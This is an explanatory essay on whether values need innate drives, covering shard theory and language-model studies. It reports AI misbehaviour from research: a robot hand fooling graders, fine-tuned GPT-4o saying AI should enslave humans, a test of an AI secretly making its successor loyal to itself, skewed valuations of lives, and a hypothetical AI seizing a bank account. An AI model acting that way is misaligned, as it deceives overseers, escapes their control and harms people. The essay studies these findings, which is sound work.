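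Early evidence suggested that such people don't really understand morality. Children as young as four say that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas talking in class would be fine. In 1995 James Blair reported that 10 psychopathic patients and prisoners in Britain didn't make this distinction, while 10 others did. The psychopathic group treated everything as seriously wrong, including talking in class, and Blair suspected that they were trying to make a good impression.

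In a 2012 study, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked which ones, so that prisoners couldn't look good by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners did, but some components of the score did, and so did IQ. A 2018 review by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined 23 studies and found only weak correlations, between 0.1 and 0.2, between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment. So people high in psychopathic traits mostly know what others consider wrong, though perhaps slightly less well than most people do.

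The differences in emotional response are larger. Niels Birbaumer and his colleagues showed 10 psychopathic men and 10 other men a series of faces, some of which came just before painful pressure. Both groups could report which faces predicted the pain. The other men also began to sweat slightly when those faces appeared, but the psychopathic men didn't. Blair and his colleagues found a similarly weak sweating response when psychopathic prisoners looked at pictures of people in distress, though not when they looked at threatening pictures.

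In 2013 Harma Meffert, Valeria Gazzola and their colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders while they watched films of one hand stroking, hitting or pushing away another. Regions that respond both to one's own experience and to other people's were less active than in a comparison group, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt. The offenders seemed able to understand and even share a feeling when asked, but they didn't do so spontaneously.

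Attempts to teach them empathy have had mixed results. In the late 1960s and 1970s, a secure hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario, ran an intense programme in which patients spent up to 80 hours a week in group therapy meant to build empathy and responsibility. Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier later compared its patients with similar offenders who had gone to prison instead. These are the shares who committed another violent offence:

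| | After the programme | After prison |
|---|---|---|
| High psychopathy scores | 77% | 55% |
| Lower scores | 22% | 39% |

The same teaching seems to have helped one group and made the other worse, though the programme was strange, with LSD and long nude sessions, and did not assign patients at random. In a footnote to *Two subsystems*, Byrnes mentions a teacher from a similar attempt who concluded that they had accidentally run "a finishing school", because the students had got better at faking empathy. A Wisconsin unit for violent teenagers with psychopathic traits later used frequent small rewards for good behavior. Michael Caldwell and his colleagues found that in the two years after release, its patients were less than half as likely to commit violence as similar teenagers who had received the usual treatment. Byrnes also notes that appeals to self-interest, especially the wish to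 stay out of prison, can make very destructive people less destructive. Teaching seems to work better when it appeals to drives a person already has.

A child's lack of empathy seems to depend on both inheritance and parenting. Luke Hyde and his colleagues studied 561 adopted children. Severe antisocial behavior in the biological mother predicted callous behavior in the child at 27 months, although most of these mothers had had little or no contact with the child. Children whose adoptive mothers praised and encouraged them more at 18 months were less callous later, and for them the link to the biological mother's behavior largely disappeared.

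Ordinary children also differ in what kind of moral teaching works on them. Grazyna Kochanska found in 1997 that among fearful toddlers, gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience a few years later. It made little difference to fearless toddlers, presumably because they weren't worried enough about disapproval. For them, a warm and cooperative relationship with the mother predicted conscience instead. This fits James's guess that children can learn a moral lesson through several different drives. A learner with only curiosity and a wish to survive would have none of those drives, so its teachers could influence it only by threatening to switch it off.

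Psychopathic people are an imperfect test of a learner with few drives, because they have nearly all the usual human drives. Some of these, such as the desire for dominance, may work against the values they are taught. Many are also impulsive and bad at shifting their attention, which could explain some of their behavior without any defect in caring. But they show that a person can grow up among other people, learn most of their morality and still be little motivated by it.

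### How a taste for juice might become a value

If drives have to be in place before teaching can work, they might still be few and simple. In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who also studies AI, proposed a theory of how simple rewards could grow into the whole range of human values. They call it shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. The theory assumes that the cortex starts out more or less random in its fine detail, that it learns to predict its inputs, and that rewards strengthen whatever led to them. Pope told the story of a baby and a pouch of juice:

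1. The baby gets hold of a pouch by luck and sucks some juice from it. An innate circuit responds to the sugar and produces reward.
2. The brain strengthens the thoughts and movements that came just before. Next time a pouch is right in front of the baby, the baby is more likely to grab it.
3. One day the pouch is off to the side. The baby happens to turn toward it, gets juice again, and becomes more likely to turn.
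4. Meanwhile the baby has been building a world model, and now knows that the pouch is still behind it when it looks away. The influences that used to trigger a grab begin to favor any plan that the world model predicts will end in juice.
5. The child can now want juice that is in a refrigerator in another room, and ask for it.

The reward circuit still detects only sugar. It contains no information about pouches, refrigerators or asking politely.

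*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Turner worked, applies the same process to friendship. When a person tells a joke and a friend smiles, the smile produces reward. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to see the friend, and over time these thoughts develop into a lasting concern for friendship.

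Shards compete by bidding for plans, and each bid is weighted by how active the shard is. Suppose a child's juice shard bids 4 for staying in the kitchen and the friendship shard bids 5 for going outside. While the child is looking at a juice pouch, the juice shard is fully active and the friendship shard is 20% active, so staying in the kitchen wins by 4 to 1. When a friend shouts in the street, the activity levels swap and going outside wins by 5 to 0.8. According to the theory, people have a great many of these influences and no single function that scores outcomes the same way in every context. An observer could still write one formula for the child's choices, but it would have to include what the child was seeing and hearing.

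This also suggests why people who understand that juice is rewarding don't set out to maximise reward. If someone offered the child a machine that stimulated the reward circuit directly, the juice shard wouldn't make the child more likely to choose it, because the predicted outcome includes no juice.

Shard theory has much of what Cannell wanted. It needs only simple rewards to begin with, and most of the content of the learner's values comes from experience. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, introduced it in a 2023 episode as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), is more explicit about the goal, which is to predict the values of any reinforcement learner, human or artificial, from its history of rewards.

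But the friendship example works only because a friend's smile already triggers reward. If an AI is rewarded only for getting electricity, telling a joke that earns a smile but no charge won't change what it wants. If smiling people tend to plug it in, it may come to like jokes as a way to get power. A learner can build thousands of values from a few rewards, but which values it builds will still depend on what triggers those rewards.

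### Desires, genes and a reward button

Byrnes agrees with much of this but has repeatedly complained about the wording. In the comments on *The heritability of human values*, a 2022 critique of shard theory by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, Byrnes says that what Pope and Turner call values are desires. He likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbor Dani and perhaps 5,000 other things. No gene makes him like the river in particular, though genes may have shaped his sense of beauty, and he'd like it a bit more if he had had his first kiss there. So if "values" means things like this, the claim that genes don't directly specify them is true but unsurprising.

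He also objects to Pope and Turner's description of the reward circuitry as "crude". He considers it intricate, even though he allows only thousands of lines for it and a full description of an adult's desires might run to millions or billions.

Miller's own objection was that values are heritable. If genes set up a few basic rewards before birth and experience did the rest, he argued, the influence of genes should fade as children grow up, but for many psychological traits it increases. Byrnes wasn't surprised by this. He imagines a girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but who never hears any as a child. By adulthood she has met more people and read more books, and has found the ideas that suit her. Pope and Turner replied that they had never meant to deny genetic influence. They roughly expected genes to explain about half of the variation in values, and the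 theory was meant to explain how genes could do this without being able to locate learned concepts in the brain.

Alice's case is a problem for the upbringing argument. Her parents' values may seem secure as long as she knows no others. But an AI that has read most of what people have written has already encountered the alternatives, and its innate rewards will influence which ones appeal to it.

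Miller added that evolution probably made our reward circuits hard for other people to alter, because anyone who could rewrite what we want would take advantage of us. Developers don't face that obstacle with an AI. Byrnes points out that they choose its reward function and could even give themselves a button that delivers reward, while parents can't reach into a child's reward system or read the child's thoughts. He thinks that developers who could see the AI's innermost plans and pressed the button only when the plans were good would probably end up with an AI that shared their aims. But he describes the ability to see those plans as magical. A developer who sees only behavior will also reward a convincing imitation of good behavior. In one case, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, which made the people grading it think it had grasped the ball.

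Turner answered a similar worry by pointing to humans, the only general intelligences known to have developed human-compatible values. If shard theory is right, they did so through reward and reinforcement, so anyone who argues that such a process is bound to fail would have to explain why it works in people. James had already proposed in 2010 that it works because people start with the right drives.

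### Is a cortex without drives harmless?

Jeff Hawkins thinks the cortex's model of the world has no goals of its own. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that engineers who copy the cortex would therefore get intelligence without greed, aggression or the fear of death, which come from older parts of the brain, and that the machines wouldn't seek power unless somebody gave them a reason to. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares the cortex as Hawkins describes it to a map lying on a table, which will never do anything dangerous.

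The patients who lost all initiative after damage to the basal ganglia give Hawkins's premise some support, since their knowledge produced very little action by itself. Byrnes also accepts the premise, but objects that nobody plans to build only the map. Hawkins expects future machines to have goals, so their safety depends on where those goals come from, and Byrnes complains that Hawkins hardly discusses how to design them. Byrnes admits that his summary may be a little unkind.

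The drives that Byrnes expects developers to add, such as one for increasing a bank balance, would be unlike any animal's. A weak AI could raise the balance only by doing something useful, but a more capable one could borrow the money or hack into the bank.

In an exchange with Byrnes about this example, Cannell agreed that an AI with curiosity and a drive to increase a bank balance would obviously be a disaster once it surpassed human ability. It would do best by taking control of the account, and its owner would no longer matter. Byrnes thought there was a good chance that someone would build it anyway. Cannell had suggested in 2010 that a cortex and some imprinting might be enough, but he had since come to think that empathy and altruism depend partly on purpose-built circuits. He thought a capable AI could do without these circuits, but that designers should try to include them. He worried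 that they would be more fragile than the general learning system and harder to scale up.

One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that people could build roughly a cortex by itself and direct it with something very different from biological drives, such as written instructions, which is how people already use language models.

### Building a social instinct

If children adopt moral lessons because of their social instincts, an engineer who wants an AI to adopt them too needs to know how those instincts work, and nobody knows that in any detail. The explanation might resemble the one for imprinting, which involves a crude detector, a reward and a process that attaches them to the right individual. Sympathy is harder to explain this way, because the detector would have to respond to how someone else feels.

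Byrnes thinks that, by default, researchers will put off this problem until an AGI is already running. To build a capable AGI, they need a learning algorithm and perhaps a drive for curiosity, but they don't need to understand guilt, so labs competing for results will leave altruism for later. The relevant circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem may turn out to be "a frightfully complicated mess", and he would rather work them out in advance. In a November 2025 post, he proposed an innate drive he calls Approval Reward, which makes it rewarding when people we care about think well of us, and tried to derive both norm enforcement and status-seeking from it. In another post that year, he called for a research field of reward function design. He doesn't claim to have a solution, and says nobody yet knows how to program any innate drive that would reliably keep an AGI under control.

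Genes have to attach a drive to a concept before the brain has learned it, but an engineer can wait until training is over. A reader suggested to Byrnes that a reward system could be pointed at concepts a trained model had already learned. Byrnes had sketched something similar in 2023. The engineer would find the pattern of activity that represents a concept such as human flourishing and set its learned value high, so that the AI would favor plans that activated that pattern. He called this a plan for "mediocre alignment". It depends on the AI's concept of flourishing being close enough to ours that even a powerful search for things that fit it would find things we also consider flourishing. Cannell would be right that the AI had learned what flourishing means from people, but it would care about flourishing only because an engineer had raised the concept's value.

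## Do language models get values from learning alone?

Large language models are neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. People already direct them with written instructions instead of biological drives. These models come closer than earlier machines to the AI Cannell described in 2010, which would start out blank and take its morality from human culture. Nobody gave them hunger, pain or a wish to survive, yet they discuss moral questions fluently and turn down some requests as unethical.

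### Prediction first, then reward

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is −ln(probability it gave the token that came next). If it gives "broke" a probability of 60% after "The cup fell off the counter and", and "broke" comes next, the loss is 0.51. A small adjustment to the network might raise the probability to 70% and lower the loss to 0.36. As with the kitchen robot's camera, the loss ranks predictions rather than outcomes, and the network gets no reward for anything that happens in the world.

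Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If the text introduces a conversation with a helpful assistant, the model predicts what the assistant would write next. It then works much like the kitchen robot that does whatever it predicts its owner would do, except that the model predicts a character it has learned about from text.

Developers then use post-training to make this character more reliable. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which is more prediction, but on example conversations that show the behavior they want. Next, people or other AI systems compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the better answer a higher score. A common rule is:

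probability that answer A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r is the reward model's score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A should win about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers also reward models for results a computer can check, such as a correct mathematical answer or a program that passes its tests. When a model works through a long task on a computer, its actions affect what it sees next, and the reward depends on how the task turns out. At that stage the model has a reward function in the ordinary sense.

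In an animal, the reward function exists before learning starts. A language model's reward model is often itself a modified language model, so it starts with whatever pretraining taught it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favored words about agency (roughly, personal achievement), while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about communion (roughly, connection with others). The underlying pretrained models differed in the same way. So the reward model used in post-training gets some of its standards from text.

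Developers rarely publish exactly how they divide training between the stages. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), pretraining typically accounts for most of the computing power and data. The paper's experimental models were trained on about 550 billion tokens before post-training, then on about 4 billion (0.7% of the total) during supervised fine-tuning, and finally on 270,000 comparisons between answers. Reinforcement learning's share has grown quickly at some companies, though. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of chip time to train its V3 model and another 147,000 hours, about 5% as much, to turn it into the reasoning model R1. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computing power as pretraining.

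The computing power used in a training stage doesn't reliably show how much that stage contributes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that base models can already do much of what post-trained assistants do. Given enough attempts at each problem, a base model solves at least as many problems as its post-trained version. On this evidence, post-training mostly makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce.

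### How much can a reward tell a model?

Reward also carries very little information per hour of training. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn from in an hour by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

To see where such numbers come from, suppose a model gives each correct next token a probability of 50%. Each token then carries one bit of information, so 10,000 tokens of text carry 10,000 bits. If the model instead writes 10,000 tokens of its own and then learns only whether it passed or failed, the information it gets is at most:

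information = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result gives the model, on average, 1 bit of information if it passes half the time, 0.47 bits if it passes 10% of the time, and 0.08 bits if it passes 1% of the time. For a task that takes a million tokens, the model therefore gets an average of at most one bit per million tokens.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate how much reinforcement learning it takes to improve a model. A model can also give better answers by using more computing power when it answers. Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much of that computing power typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), describes the data on this as thin and notes that the cost of reaching a given level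 of ability falls fast.

Both of Ord's papers are about ability, and they don't imply that reward has little effect on values. A base model is trained on the words of nurses, swindlers, saints and fictional murderers, and can imitate all of them. If it has already learned how each would behave, a small amount of further training could determine which of them it imitates with users.

### Fitting a utility function to a chatbot

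A thoughtful answer to a moral question may only be a good prediction of what a thoughtful person would write. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at whether a model's choices are consistent with one another, which is how decision theorists usually identify a value system. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between two at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the order of the options.

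They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these choices. In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), because a model doesn't always give the same answer. The chance that it chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ uses the bell curve to convert the result to a probability. If x has an average utility of 1.0 and y has 0.2, each with a variance of 0.32, the fraction is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted the utilities to some of the choices and tested them on others.

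The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. Circular preferences became rarer, occurring in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. These models also came closer to valuing gambles as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that "value systems have already emerged in AIs".

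Some of the preferences were disturbing. To compare different goods, the researchers fitted a curve of this form for each one, where N is the quantity:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The model values two quantities equally if their utilities are equal. If two goods have a = 1 and their b values differ by 2.3, then ten units of one are worth one unit of the other, because e^2.3 is about 10. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. No developer would have written such a rule on purpose. Different companies' models also became more alike as they became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learn from much of the same text.

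But the experiment doesn't show that pretraining alone produces these preferences, because most of the experiments used only chat and instruction-following models, all of which had been through post-training.

### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version stayed much the same when tested in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long software logs. Other researchers have found changes that have a larger effect.

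In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted the models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries. They also report that high-level findings of the utility study don't replicate when the answer options include indifference.

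The original researchers had similarly noticed that when a model seemed to have no preference, it sometimes chose "A" whichever outcome had that label. They interpreted this as indifference, and averaging the results from both orders turns it into a 50–50 choice. This correction is reasonable, but forcing a choice can still make weak preferences look more definite than they are.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task instead of the wording. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The models preferred saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to debt. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two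 contexts. For the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another.

For six of seven world regions, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the task changed the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wanted to read. A person may also argue differently in a school essay than in a Reddit post. Even so, these results don't support attributing a single exchange rate to the model.

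Another test changes the outcomes themselves. Suppose a model chooses relief from a disease's symptoms over some other benefit. It should choose a full cure over that benefit at least as often. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 ladders of seven outcomes, each rung better than the one below. They compared every rung with the same 30 outside statements and counted how often a model's preference for the ladder never fell as the rungs got better:

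| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model wasn't the most consistent, and time to reason improved consistency more than size did. The test is strict because even one small dip counts as a failure. A model that put the seven rungs in random order, with no ties, would pass only once in 5,040 tries on average. So these models respond to how good an outcome is, but less consistently than one would expect if a fixed utility function determined their choices.

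### Do the preferences motivate anything?

A model might rank outcomes consistently but do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest. The second robot in the last section could explain why waking its owner was inconsiderate, but it still washed plates at night. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) looked for a similar gap between preference and action in seven language models.

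Utilities fitted to each model's choices predicted about 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant summaries and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. Each was told that it was in a competition and that, if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the task and low in the other. Other language models compared the results without knowing which version each came from.

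| What the researchers compared | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| A strong appeal for effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", or "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Funding for an outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Funding for a harmful cause, or no sponsor | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when told to try harder, but their own preferred outcomes made no reliable difference, since 51.2% is too close to chance. They may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may have treated every writing task as worth doing equally well, as a conscientious person might. In the last row, however, the models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. Post-training probably targets such causes directly. So these models respond to some outcomes, but their answers to forced choices are a poor guide to which ones.

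The open-ended questions in *Utility Engineering* only elicited the same kind of choice in a freer form, although the answers seemed to show preferences guiding behavior. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model would work harder for what it had chosen, which is closer to what people usually mean by wanting something.

### What does pretraining contribute by itself?

Researchers can't simply ask base models the same questions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tried this with three base models, which chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time on every set of questions. The paper rightly leaves these answers out of its analysis, because the models had not learned to answer in the required format. A base model may have learned a great deal about what people value without being able to express it by typing a number.

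Comparisons of base and post-trained models suggest that post-training moves different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined conflicts between a person's own preferences and the norms of their culture. After instruction tuning, Llama moved furthest toward allowing personal preferences, and Qwen moved slightly in that direction, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved toward following cultural norms. The models may therefore learn similar values in pretraining, while developers' choices in post-training affect which of those values a user sees.

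The most direct evidence about pretraining comes from Tice and colleagues, who trained language models from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most documents that discussed AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in them for the other.

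The researchers then described a situation to each model and offered two actions. In one example, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. To avoid the problem with base models, they had included multiple-choice questions in the training text. They also wrote synthetic documents for only some of the test situations and kept the rest for a separate check. The figures show how often the base models chose the bad action, before any post-training:

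| What the model read about AI | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would choose the bad action 50% of the time, so the results for ordinary text don't show a strong inclination to misbehave. The drop to 9% and 6% is far more impressive, especially since the 6% is for situations the added documents didn't cover.

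All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra examples of good behavior. Oddly, the model trained on extra examples of bad behavior also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training.

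The researchers changed what these models would choose by changing the stories they were trained on, without giving any reward. That fits Cannell's view that a learner can absorb conduct from its culture. But the researchers told the base model in a prompt that it was an AI assistant, and they describe their test as a measure of how the model predicts such an assistant will behave. The test shows what kind of character the model has learned to expect. Multiple-choice answers can't settle whether the model cares about what happens.

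### A little bad code

If post-training mainly selects a character, a small amount of the wrong training might select the wrong one. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues found something like this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. Afterward, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

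Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It didn't happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, so the misalignment seems to have come from what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model starts out treating its assistant as 99% likely to be helpful and 1% likely to be malicious. A malicious assistant would slip insecure code into an answer half the time, and a helpful one would do so by accident 1% of the time. After one such example, the probability that the assistant is malicious is:

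(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 34%

After two examples, the probability is 96%. If a teacher asked for the code, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the probability would stay at 1%. The calculation shows how a narrow lesson could affect everything a model does, although fine-tuning doesn't literally work this way and Betley's model still answered most of the questions normally.

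Later research supports the idea that the bad character is already in the model. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that controlled the effect. The pattern was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. A few hundred examples of good behavior were enough to reverse the damage. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a model's internal activity on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how badly it would answer them afterward. This worked with activity from both the purely pretrained model and the instruction-tuned one.

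These results are evidence against the view that a model's good conduct rests on firm values of its own. People also sometimes change after doing one bad thing, but writing careless code doesn't normally lead a programmer to endorse enslaving humanity.

### Is a predictor without a goal intelligent?

Richard Sutton, who helped invent reinforcement learning, thinks language models lack a goal, which he considers more basic than good values. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that having a goal is essential to intelligence. Without one, he argued, no action is better than another, so a system can't tell whether it has done the right thing. Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal. Sutton replied that a goal has to concern the world, and that predicting a token doesn't influence which token comes next.

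Patel later replied that "imitation learning is just short horizon RL", according to the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript. He meant that one can treat each token as a tiny episode in which the model acts once and gets a reward for a correct guess. This doesn't quite answer Sutton, because the guesses still don't affect what comes next.

Pretraining can also teach a model much faster than reinforcement learning can. If a model gives the right word a probability of 0.1%, pretraining shows it the word immediately. Under reinforcement learning, it would have to try about 1,000 times on average before it produced the word and got a reward. Text can therefore give a model a head start, and Patel thought researchers could build on it by letting models learn from the results of their own actions.

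Developers now do a good deal of training with rewards, which weakens Sutton's objection to language models as a whole. A model rewarded for writing working programs was trained toward a result in the world, even if a narrow one. His objection still applies to pretraining. He also complained that language models stop learning when people start using them. One reply, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, is that a whole system can keep learning even if the language model inside it doesn't. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence.

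Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, discussed Sutton's view with Patel in October 2025. Sutton had taken animals as his model of intelligence, and Karpathy objected that animals start with a great deal built in. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, which it can't have learned by trial and error. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they use pretraining as a cruder substitute, giving a network its starting point by having it imitate people. He said the results are more like ghosts than animals.

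If Karpathy is right, pretraining does for a language model some of what evolution did for the zebra, so the model is not a blank learner when reinforcement learning starts. He agreed with Ord's general point about reward and compared reinforcement learning to sucking supervision through a straw.

The following month Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, suggested to Patel that emotions may be the missing part. He described a man who, much like Damasio's Elliot, had lost his emotions through brain damage and took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever inferred that emotions act as a kind of value function, which judges how things are going before the final outcome, as when a chess player who loses a queen knows before checkmate that something went wrong.

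Sutskever thought evolution had built in some of this value function, a part better described as innate drives. He suspected that human emotions are fairly simple and that this is why they still work in a world so different from the one they evolved in, though he conceded that hunger is a bad guide when food is plentiful. Social desires puzzled him more because, like Turner, he couldn't see how genes could make a person care about something as abstract as social standing.

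The argument from brain damage has the same weakness as Elliot's case, because the man once had normal emotions. It is also unclear whether a language model needs anything like a feeling to choose. It already has a way to select its next word, and after reinforcement learning its choices reflect past success. Sutskever may still be right that judging its progress better partway through a task would help the model learn from fewer attempts. That would ease the problem Ord described, since the model would get many signals per task instead of one.

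### Building a scientist that wants nothing

Sutton sees the absence of goals as a defect, but Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would like to preserve it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI that would explain the world without trying to change it. Its world model generates theories about what causes the observed data, and its inference system uses those theories to give the probability of an answer to a question.

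They contrast this with a language model, which learns to model what people write. If many people write that they are afraid of death, a language model learns to write the same thing when it plays a person. Scientist AI would treat each such sentence as evidence about its author and try to explain why the author wrote it, so it could learn about fear without writing as if it were afraid.

To keep it from becoming an agent, the researchers give it no lasting goals and allow it only to compute probabilities. They think either restriction might be enough, but include both for safety.

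*AI and World Models* (2026) describes how such a system could screen the actions of a more ordinary AI. Suppose an AI agent tries to delete some files, and Scientist AI estimates a 2% chance that this would cause serious harm. If the owner has set the limit at 1%, it blocks the deletion. To do this well, the system would have to predict people's actions as well as physical events.

This arrangement still needs values, because somebody has to define "serious harm" and choose the 1%. It moves those values from the part that holds the knowledge into a rule that people can read and change, which could well be an advantage.

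A more serious difficulty is that an accurate answering machine is easy to turn into an agent. An engineer could ask it which action would be most likely to fill the plate rack, take that action and ask again. In this loop, a system with no goals of its own would pursue whatever goal the engineer wrote into the question. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build such agents. A system that does science also needs a way to choose experiments. People can choose them, or the system can calculate which would be most informative, but if it also carried them out itself, it would in effect have a drive for knowledge. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that the system might become an agent, through deliberate changes or by accident, and discuss ways to reduce the risk.

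In June 2025 Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and *AI and World Models* still describes Scientist AI as a proposal. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can have no goals and still know as much as the best language models.

### Who wrote the text?

A language model's network starts with random numbers, so in that sense it learns from scratch. But nearly everything it learns from was written by people with hunger, pain, friends and rivals. They wrote "Don't touch that, it's hot" because burns hurt, and love letters, complaints about their bosses and arguments about justice because they wanted things. A network that predicts this text well has to model the writers' wants, even though it doesn't share them.

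Human drives influence both what people write about and what they say about it. During post-training, the people who write example conversations and judge answers add their own preferences. The kitchen robot's camera footage of falling cups had no comparable influence from human drives, but head-camera recordings from children did to some extent, since the child's interests determined where the camera pointed.

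Language models support part of Cannell's argument. They show that a learner without human-like innate drives can pick up much of human morality, and often act in line with it, mostly by predicting what people write. James's objection that a learner needs some unlearned mechanism still holds, but for a language model that mechanism can be as simple as a rule to output the predicted words.

Language models don't show that the values they learn could have arisen without drives. If engineers trained the same network on the writings of an alien species that enjoyed the suffering of its young, it would learn to predict those writings just as readily, and an assistant built from it would probably talk like one of the aliens. Cannell said in 2010 that an AI could get an alien morality by learning it from aliens, and a pretrained language model is very close to the kind of machine he had in mind.

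Reinforcement learning can also lead to alien behavior, a possibility he left out. A reward for passing tests contains no human text, and a model trained on it enough may learn strategies that no human writer would have recommended. As developers devote more training to such rewards, they can rely less on human writing to determine how a model behaves, and their exact choice of what to reward matters more.
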